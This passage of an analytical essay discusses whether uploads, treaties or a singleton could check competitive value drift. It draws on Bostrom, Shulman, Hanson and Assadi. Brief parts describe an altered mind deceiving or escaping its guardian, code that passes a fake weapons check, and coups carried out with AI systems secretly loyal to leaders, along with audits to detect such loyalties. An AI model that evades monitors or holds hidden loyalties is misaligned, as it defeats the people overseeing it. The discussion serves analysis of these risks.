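The argument assumes that an upload would have the original's values, which is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like a brain because the same causes operate inside it, from a simulation, which only matches the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her opinions well but behave differently in situations the diary doesn't cover. Researchers do not yet know which biological details an emulation needs, and most current brain models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. An early upload might therefore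 pass many tests but lack something important to its motives.

According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, even a faithful upload, if made only once, would tend to drift away from the original person's state of mind unless someone took steps to prevent it. People drift too, so this alone does not show that uploads would be worse placed than present humans to agree on restraint. *Uploading* notes that uploads would not automatically serve the interests of humans or of one another. That does not show it either, because humans do not automatically serve those interests, and uploads would inherit human quarrels along with human values.

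Human institutions might not carry over to uploads so easily. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds. For example, if every upload has one vote, a candidate can make a million copies of a supporter before polling day. Giving each family of copies a single vote would prevent this, but copies that have lived apart for years and now disagree would have to share it. Uploads could devise new rules, but they would start without an institution that humans can rely on.

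### Whether parity survives the change in speed

Faster copying would not necessarily leave uploads less time to think, because on powerful enough computers they would also think faster. An upload running at a hundred times human speed would experience the 398 days of the earlier example as about 109 years. Running one upload at that speed takes about as much computing power as running a hundred at normal speed, so a society could run a few very fast diplomats even if most of its members ran slowly.

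If everyone runs faster, those trying to evade an agreement also have more time. But monitors might gain more from speed than experimenters do, because the only good test of an altered mind may be to let it attempt difficult tasks, which takes a long time by its own clock. Uploads watching from faster computers could examine each stage of the test closely before the next one began.

Biological humans would gain no time from the uploads' speed and would still have only 398 days. Speed would also help little with physical work, such as building a secure data centre or searching a warehouse for hidden machines. So the parity argument is stronger for negotiations among uploads than for negotiations between uploads and everyone else.

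The size of rule-breakers' advantage matters as well as the speed of growth. *Ems evolve* suggests that society might let rule-breakers reach 1 or 2 per cent of the population before suppressing them, just as most laws aim to keep crime tolerable without eliminating it. That is dangerous if rule-breakers double in half the time others take. But changes to an existing upload might bring only a small gain in efficiency. If rule-breakers doubled every 30 days and others every 30.3, rule-breakers would need 55 years to grow from 1 per cent to parity. Growth that fast would exhaust resources much sooner. If it lasted five years, the rule-breakers' share would rise to only about 1.5 per cent.

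This hopeful calculation conflicts with what Shulman expects at subsistence, where even a modest advantage lets one lineage take another's computers, but both can be right at different stages. While everybody has room to expand, a small advantage takes effect slowly. Once every computer is in use and most uploads rent theirs, a lineage that can pay 1 per cent more may displace the others as quickly as their rental contracts expire. An agreement would therefore be much easier to keep during the expansion than after it.

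People tend to keep promises and help strangers even when they could gain by not doing so. This works well among people who mostly share these habits, but a commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the published version of Millidge's talk, expected it to collapse once fast, flexible and selfish copiers arrived. The commenter had machines in mind, and uploads would at least start with these cooperative habits. Yet the example of one willing copier in a thousand shows that uploads could produce their own selfish copiers within a year. The parity between uploads and humans is a good answer to anyone who blames uploading for human conflict, but it gives little assurance that uploads could manage that conflict as well as people do now.

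### Copies as guardians and promises without exit

Uploads would also have some advantages in keeping agreements that no human has had. Bostrom notes that they would not age and could store backup copies in scattered places, making accidental death very rare. They would therefore have more reason to care about long-term consequences, and others could hold them to account for much longer.

He proposes what he calls safety pacts for uploads who want to modify their own minds. Before the change, the upload gives someone it trusts the power to reverse it. That person watches the altered upload and restores the old version if the earlier self would not have approved of the result. The trusted person could be a copy of the upload, made before the change and given a fixed period to decide.

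Such a guardian has real authority, so the arrangement does not depend on whether the altered version still cares what its old self thinks. But the altered version must be unable to escape, deceive or overpower the guardian during the trial, and an upload that became much cleverer might manage all three. The guardian would also change as it watched. It could restart from its saved state every few days, but it would then forget what it had seen unless it left notes.

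Competition would discourage long trials. If the number of uploads doubles every 30 days, an upload that spends 30 days testing a change before copying itself falls one doubling behind a rival that skips the test. After ten such trials, the rival would have about a thousand times as many copies. Running the guardian and the altered upload a hundred times faster would cut a month-long trial to about seven hours, which might make the delay acceptable. Harm that appears only when the upload deals with slower people could still go unnoticed.

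Rivals who distrust each other need a way to tell whether a promise is sincere and to make sure it stays sincere. Human treaties do neither well, because governments can conceal their intentions and later governments can withdraw. The United States, for instance, has twice joined the Paris climate agreement and twice announced that it would leave.

Bostrom suggests that more advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and by using technology that controls their motives. Two uploads could then agree to limit copying, and each could confirm that the other was no longer able to want to cheat.

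This would be a great advantage if it worked, but it would also strengthen the kind of threats Christiano described, since an upload could make itself unable to back down. Permanent commitments would preserve any mistakes in the original bargain. And nobody knows how to identify a loyalty in a brain scan, or how to make one permanent without damaging the rest of the mind.

### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks some uploads would coordinate far more closely than any human group. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups because their members do not object to deletion.

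Human workers are tired, bored or distracted for much of the day. A superorganism could save an upload at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best and delete the rest. Its members would agree to be deleted, whereas an upload that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

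He gives reasons to think that some people would accept this. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening after drinking. Others might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway, as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country. If wages were at subsistence level, becoming several times more productive would let even a few such people take over much of the economy.

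Superorganisms could make restraint easier. Normally, a skilled upload with the right to copy itself freely would soon flood the market with its own labour. Members of a superorganism share the same aims, so they could limit their numbers without a court to enforce the limit. They could also keep those aims stable by replacing each member after a short period of work, before its experiences had changed it much, with a fresh copy of a tested original.

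Shulman extends the method to treaties. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a single lineage, might want to ban a dangerous technology but fear that inspectors would also be spies. They could form joint teams of copies from both lineages and run each team inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Everyone on a team would see the same camera feeds and test results, and each member would have a separate way to warn the outside world of a violation. Messages would be short and public, leaving little room for hidden codes, and the states would regularly restore each team from a backup so that it could not carry secrets home. If many groups joined such a system, it could grow into a singleton.

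The same abilities could help a tyrant. A ruler with billions of identical, loyal copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman allows that such a force might enforce a liberal constitution, or might create an appalling regime that never ended. Such a regime would maintain restraint on copying but might not preserve human values.

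Superorganisms might also be harder to deter from war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, so they would have an excellent reason to keep the peace. A superorganism could regard the loss as a setback, because if its survivors doubled every 30 days on captured or rebuilt computers, they would regain their old numbers in about 100 days. An agreement between superorganisms would need especially good inspection, because fear of retaliation would do less to support it.

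### Hanson's reply and some answers

Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to achieve and less useful than Shulman supposes. The parts of one brain share aims more fully than the members of a family, and a team is more united than a nation. If it were easy to spread common values across very large groups, evolution and human organisations would presumably have done more of it. People who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly if they know different facts or fail to communicate.

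He also doubted that uploads could keep their values in a separate part of the mind while everything else adapted. If one copy spends a year negotiating contracts and another spends it repairing power stations, each learns things the other does not, and there may be no way to merge this learning into one mind. A superorganism that keeps resetting its members to a common original loses most of what they learn. If it lets them adapt, their aims may diverge, and finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of effort. Making minds more loyal might also make them less agile, because people have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams.

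Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains anyway. Without being devoted to a larger group, an upload could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end it when it could no longer pay its way. Uploads would already need property law to protect them from theft and enslavement by others, so extending it to dealings among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson accepted that many workers would be copies of one highly trained upload and might coordinate somewhat better as a result. He thought this would lead at most to organisations somewhat larger than today's, and nothing close to a single organisation for all of civilisation.

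Critics of Hanson's reply pointed out that information travels at the speed of light, so distant parts of a large system could keep pooling what they learned. Hanson answered that the parts' values can diverge without complete isolation, as long as nobody can predict one part perfectly from the others. But a large group can survive some disloyalty if the rebels are too few or too weak to threaten it. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* added that members of a superorganism need only put the group's needs above their own lives, and may disagree about the rest. This is a narrower kind of loyalty, but still far more than most human organisations can expect.

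Contracts are a better reply to Shulman's argument about the economy than to his argument about treaties. A contract works because a court can enforce it, and no court has authority over two rival states. His joint inspection teams are meant to make up for the lack of a court. But both sides would have to trust the computers on which a team ran, and the team could report only on places it could examine.

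*Ems evolve* is pessimistic about such inspection. Some authority would have to be able to examine almost any software and understand it well enough that the owner could not disguise what it did. A forbidden upload might run on a private server that looks like any other from outside. One alternative is to let certain regions, perhaps a whole planet, run any software while inspecting only the information that leaves them, but the record of computer security gives little reason to expect a perfect barrier. A reliable inspection system could probably last once it existed, though the transition to it would be costly.

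### How humans have restrained genome editing

Humans have recently shown some restraint over a technology that could change what people are. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

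That statement was not binding, and enforcement falls to national governments. In a survey published in 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. None explicitly permitted the use of an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and 75 prohibited it, five with exceptions. A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, also forbids heritable changes, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it, and Britain and Germany have not. The United States Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any application involving such changes.

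In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. About 400 days later, at the end of December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. Between the announcement and the sentence, the known number of edited children rose from two to three, while in the earlier example the faster uploads would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in the same time.

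The restraint has mostly held since then. The organisers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, said heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time, and in May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But the same year American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease. At the start of 2026 there was still no binding worldwide treaty.

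Present humans can therefore hold back from a powerful technology without a world authority. But embryo editing was a fairly easy case. It is still risky, and most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. A country that bans editing does not fall behind its neighbours. Offenders need a clinic and a pregnancy, and even if they escape notice, their methods spread only as fast as children are born. Governments would find restraint harder if editing made workers much more productive, and harder still if those workers could copy themselves.

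Uploads would probably need to agree on restraint early. If a few cautious lineages settled the rules before large-scale copying began, they could inspect one another more thoroughly and bind themselves more firmly than under any human treaty. If they waited until many rivals were competing for scarce computers, each would have more to gain by cheating and less time to respond when others cheated. Much therefore depends on the present humans who would control the first scans.

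| | Present humans | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often decades or centuries before a faster-growing group dominates | About 13 months in the example, though fast uploads might experience it as a century |
| Number of parties | Nearly 200 states and billions of people | Perhaps a few lineages at first, but many more if copies diverge |
| Verification | Inspectors can look for clinics and births but cannot read intentions | Inspectors might read minds directly, if they could find every computer and understand the software |
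| Commitment | Governments can withdraw from treaties | Possibly permanent, for threats as well as promises |
| Gain from defecting | Small so far for genome editing, larger in arms races | Very large when wages are at subsistence, smaller for uploads that own their computers |

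## Whether anything short of a singleton could correct the course

Even if every upload and every state kept an agreement to limit copying, some ways of life would still be more profitable than others and would gain influence over time. Bostrom therefore wants a singleton to change which ones are profitable. It would need to have no outside rivals, because a rival that cared only about growth would overtake it. It would also have to stop any group inside it from becoming strong enough to overturn its constitution.

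### Taxes, subsidies and bans

The crudest policy Bostrom considers is for a singleton to ban uploads from handing their thinking over to rented modules, but the economy would then lose everything that modules do best. He prefers taxing this outsourcing and subsidising minds that stay whole. Businesses would still use modules where they saved the most money, and the singleton could raise the tax until whole minds flourished. It might still ban the most dangerous kinds of agent outright.

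The growth model shows roughly how large the tax would have to be. Suppose the wealth of fitness-maximizing agents grows at 2.5 per cent a year, that of eudaemonic agents grows at 2.0 per cent, and each group owns half of the total. A yearly tax of 0.25 per cent on the first group's wealth, paid to the second, lets both grow at 2.25 per cent and keeps their shares equal. This tax is light, but a country made up entirely of untaxed fitness-maximizing agents would still grow faster, and would be 28 per cent richer after a century if the two countries had started with equal wealth. If growth were a hundred times faster, the tax would have to be 25 per cent a year, and the untaxed country would gain the same lead in one year.

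Bostrom wants to make the total resources of eudaemonic agents as large as possible, or at least to keep them from falling to zero. He does not want to eliminate every agent that cares only about growth, because robots that owned property but felt nothing might make the world so rich that eudaemonic agents gained even as their share fell. For example, if the economy grew a hundredfold and eudaemonic agents held a tenth of it, they would have ten times the resources of the entire original economy.

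People who value art and leisure might not need a tax if they could protect their way of life with their own money, but Bostrom doubts this would work because of theft, changing values and the difficulty of paying for public goods. Each side could steal from the other, but the less productive side would probably lose more than it took. People can also fail to fund a public good that is worth far more to them than it costs. Suppose a million people would each pay up to 100 to ensure that worthwhile lives survive, and a fund of 10 million would be enough. Everyone would gain if each paid 10, but one person's 10 is only a millionth of the fund, so each person has a reason to keep the money.

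National governments already punish theft and collect taxes to pay for public goods, so Bostrom's three reasons count more against an unregulated market than for a singleton. But a national government cannot stop foreign competitors from overtaking it, and his case for a singleton depends on this limit.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi's 2023 paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* identifies a world government as only one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. Another is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers keep one another from doing things that benefit whoever does them but that nobody wants to become universal. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let each power protect itself so easily that it could ignore how fast its rivals were growing.

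Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three are missing. Having one of them does not guarantee success, because a world government might simply govern badly. His formula therefore gives a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The paper does not give a number for any of the three factors. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi said that multiplying his own estimates gave roughly one tenth, but he did not say what they were. If the three factors were equal, each would be about 0.46, so each safeguard would have about a 54 per cent chance of appearing when the earlier ones had failed. That chance would have to exceed 78 per cent for the minimum to fall below 1 per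 cent. The calculation also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI first.

Assadi thinks history can be read as evidence for or against a future world government. People have gone from living in small bands to empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* makes the stronger claim that several prominent theories of international relations imply humanity will probably unite if it avoids extinction. Even then, Assadi notes, a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

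Conquest is another route to world government. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to about 15 per cent during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. This is probably too high, because a country that grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did would reach about 75 per cent. Weaker countries with nuclear weapons might still be able to hold out. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but an attack on it would be extremely dangerous.

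Assadi's example of defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land on the continents, but for a long time they could not reach the most isolated islands. Some Andaman islanders still live by hunting and gathering. Distance might protect people in space too, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years.

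It is unclear whether space favours defenders before then. They might see attackers coming from far away, but a small, fast projectile could devastate a planet. Defence also protects only what a group already holds. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi accepted that a rush for unclaimed stars could favour the people most obsessed with claiming them, even if nobody used force.

He also points to a difficulty for every remedy. The more competition determines history, the more reason people have to worry about an evolutionary future, but the less reason to think their decisions can prevent it.

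### Agreements between independent powers

Assadi is more hopeful about multilateral coordination than about world government, partly because it would also reduce the risk of war. He draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics, who found that people who share a resource often manage it without a state. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for the places. Each fisher then moved one place a day. They did not need inspectors, because anyone who cheated would be taking another fisher's place.

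A fisher who cheated in Alanya would have had a neighbour to notice it, and would have gained only some extra fish. A secret laboratory that breeds ruthless uploads has no such neighbour, and a group that evades limits on growth becomes harder to stop the longer it escapes notice.

States may fail to reach an agreement that would suit them both. Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states go to war. Suppose two countries both believe that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and that fighting would cost each of them 10. War is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave the first between 50 and 70. But if they split the resources 60–40, the first country may then be strong enough to demand more, and it cannot prove in advance that it won't.

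Value drift makes this problem harder because the fast-growing side gains strength even if it never breaks the agreement. A group with 1 per cent of influence might accept strict limits today, but if those limits reduce its growth advantage without removing it, the group will eventually be strong enough to reject them.

One remedy is to make each country deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, as the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties. The longer a breach goes unnoticed, the larger the deposit must be. If cheating adds half a percentage point to the annual growth of a country's wealth, a year of it makes the country about 0.5 per cent richer, and a deposit of 1 per cent of its wealth would outweigh that gain. If nobody noticed for a century, the country would be 65 per cent richer, and no affordable deposit would deter it. Somebody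 also has to hold the deposits, and an institution with enough money to discipline every country would have some of the power of a world government.

Rivals might instead jointly build machines that enforce a deal automatically, but they would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a flaw in the software. The Underhanded C Contest challenged programmers to write harmful code that looked innocent. Its 2015 task was to corrupt a program that checks whether an object is a nuclear weapon. The winning entry accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a weapon, so a country could have used it to pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept. Better programming languages may make such tricks harder, but Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

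Wealth may also make people more willing to compromise. Assadi, drawing on unpublished work by Garfinkel, imagines two equally rich people, one of whom could attack the other with a 60 per cent chance of taking the other's wealth and a 40 per cent chance of dying. The attack is more tempting if each has $1,000 than if each has a billion, because a second billion would hardly change the winner's life. But an agent that valued every extra dollar equally would attack at any level of wealth, since it would end up with 1.2 times its wealth on average. The fitness-maximizing agents that most worry Bostrom are much like this, so growing wealth would pacify them least.

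### Trade between different values

Groups that cannot agree on what is good might still be able to trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also combine their aims. A group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each might get more of what it values than if they had split the resources evenly.

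Trade works best between people who want different things. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer environmentalists. Trade is hardest between groups that always want more resources and value distant galaxies as much as near ones, because they all want the same resources.

Fitness-maximizing agents would probably be such a group. Eudaemonic agents who were content with the Milky Way might still secure peace by giving up their claim to everything beyond it. But those who wanted as many happy lives as possible would consider those terms terrible.

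Threats could make trade worse than useless. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he is worse off than if she had never been there. People with good values may be especially easy to exploit, since they are less likely to make threats themselves.

Even a few threats could do great damage if someone carried them out. On some moral views, suffering counts for much more than happiness. If 2 per cent of all resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere did good, the harm would cancel all the good done by the other 98 per cent.

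MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other ways trade could fail. If a few people held all the power, the best values might have nobody to bargain for them. A majority might ban something a minority treasured, even if the majority cared little about it. An early decision might shut off the best futures before anyone could bargain over them.

Trade also cannot replace a way to control competition. It helps people share the benefits of a stable order, but it depends on enforceable contracts and protection against threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible. They are less sure that a legal system capable of preventing threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

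### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A treaty that permanently bound every power would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Assadi treats world government and strong coordination as separate conditions, but admits the boundary may be unclear. He cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789).

Bostrom's broad definition makes it hard to find a permanent solution that would not count as a singleton. Some weaker arrangements clearly fall outside it, however:

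| Arrangement | What happens if a power wants to leave | Is it a singleton in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that states may renounce | It leaves | No |
| Treaty backed by deposits | It leaves and loses its deposit | No, unless nobody could bear the loss |
| Coalition that polices one technology everywhere | It can leave, but still cannot use the technology | Probably not, if the coalition has little control over taxes and territory |
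| Permanent alliance that enforces its laws on all members | It cannot leave | Yes |
| Universal moral code that enforces itself | Everyone else punishes or shuns it | Yes, if the code can coordinate world society |

A coalition that polices one technology could plausibly slow drift without a singleton. If most of the world's powers could detect and stop unlimited copying anywhere, they could leave other matters to individual states. But copying is only one source of advantage. Each time someone found another, the coalition would have to extend its powers, and it might gradually become a singleton.

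A treaty that sometimes fails could also be worth having. Suppose it removes the growth advantage of fitness-maximizing agents in nine years out of ten. If they grow half a percentage point faster than others in the remaining years, agents who started with 1 per cent of all influence would need about 9,190 years to reach half, instead of 919. The 398 days in the example of competing uploads would become about eleven years.

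Such a delay does not solve the problem if competition continues forever, and Bostrom's claim is about the very long run. But people could use the time to negotiate something better, or to develop defences that made further agreement unnecessary. Even a singleton might not secure permanent peace. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, pointed out to Assadi that the same challenges would return whenever civilisations from two planets met.

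### Tyranny, decay and internal drift

Bostrom acknowledges the danger of permanent tyranny, and Assadi quotes a 2008 chapter on it, "The Totalitarian Threat" by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan argued that the leaders of a totalitarian world state would have no foreign example of a better way of life. Assadi thinks such examples helped bring down the Soviet Union, whose leaders could see that other places were doing better. Caplan added that stagnation might even make a totalitarian world state more stable, because officials would find the rule "Avoid all change" easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threatened the regime.

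Hanson fears that a world government would decay, but decay might not prevent permanent tyranny. Decaying states usually fall because rivals or rebels replace them. If a world government had no rivals and rebels could not organise, it might become incompetent and still be very hard to remove.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also worries that a world government might destroy civilisation or prevent people from colonising the universe. Bostrom's plan makes the second possibility more plausible. He suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale space colonisation until it knew how to control its colonies, but a government that feared losing control might never decide it was ready.

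Bostrom would solve the problem of distant colonies by giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. Safety checks would improve over time, so that the chance of defection approached zero. That chance would have to fall quickly because the number of colonisers would be growing. If their number doubled every generation while each one's chance of defecting halved, the expected number of new defectors would stay constant.

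Competition could also return inside the government. Officials compete for promotion, and those who want power most may be the ones who rise. Officials would also be tempted to weaken Bostrom's tax on fitness-maximizing agents, because the agents who paid it would be the most productive in the economy and could offer the most in return. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi mentioned Ostrom's observation that anyone who says a government solves the problem of keeping promises must still explain how the government keeps its own.

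### How AI could hold an institution steady

The 2022 Forethought report *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions built on AGI could prevent internal drift for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Assadi, who cites their work, explains why AGI might succeed where earlier institutions failed. People lose information when they write down what they value, and books can be lost. AGI systems could correct errors in their stored data and, unlike human leaders, would not have to age or die. If their goals drifted anyway, someone might be able to restore an earlier version.

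Digital copying can make records very durable. Suppose eleven computers in different places store the same text, and each has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its copy in any year. At the end of each year they all restore the version that most of them hold. The text could be lost only if at least six copies fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that happening even once in a million years is less than 1 in 2,000.

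But a single design flaw could corrupt every copy at once, and perfect storage doesn't ensure that anyone will follow the text. Assadi said in the Hear This Idea interview that many Bibles still exist, but that it isn't clear whether people practise the Bible's values. An AGI would have to apply its founders' words to situations they had never imagined. To do this faithfully, it would need to preserve their judgement as well as their instructions.

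*Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, had described lock-in as a weak part of its author's argument about AI, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 report supplied one, but nobody has tested such an institution. *Here Are The Pathways*, which draws on research from 2025, focuses on how a small group might seize control of an institution of this kind. For example, leaders might stage a coup using AI systems secretly loyal to them, so the post recommends audits for hidden loyalties.

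If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, people have reason to worry less about a singleton decaying and more about it lasting. *What is lock-in?* reports a 2021 definition by Riedel under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton exists and its values do not change. An AGI singleton that completely stopped its values from drifting would therefore have locked them in, whether they were good or bad.

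### Whose values a singleton would preserve

A singleton would begin with the values of its creators. Assadi warns that competition can change what people want before they can choose their future. They might then stop the competition and still choose a future their ancestors would have rejected. Bostrom's argument adds to this worry, because the powers best able to found a singleton would probably be those that had competed most successfully.

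If Hanson is right about cultural drift, a singleton founded today might protect norms that lead to a shrinking population. Waiting to found one would give people more time to find errors in their values, but it would also give selection and undirected drift more time to change those values. Even if people could restore an AI's earlier goals, someone would have to decide which version was right.

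Founders of a singleton who were unsure of their own values could reserve territory and wealth for many ways of life, including some they disliked. This would preserve communities that might later persuade the rest that the founders had been wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some moral views would be almost fully satisfied with a small fraction of all resources, and recommend giving those views that much. The founders would still need to set limits, because a community might use its share to keep slaves or to copy itself until it could threaten its neighbours.
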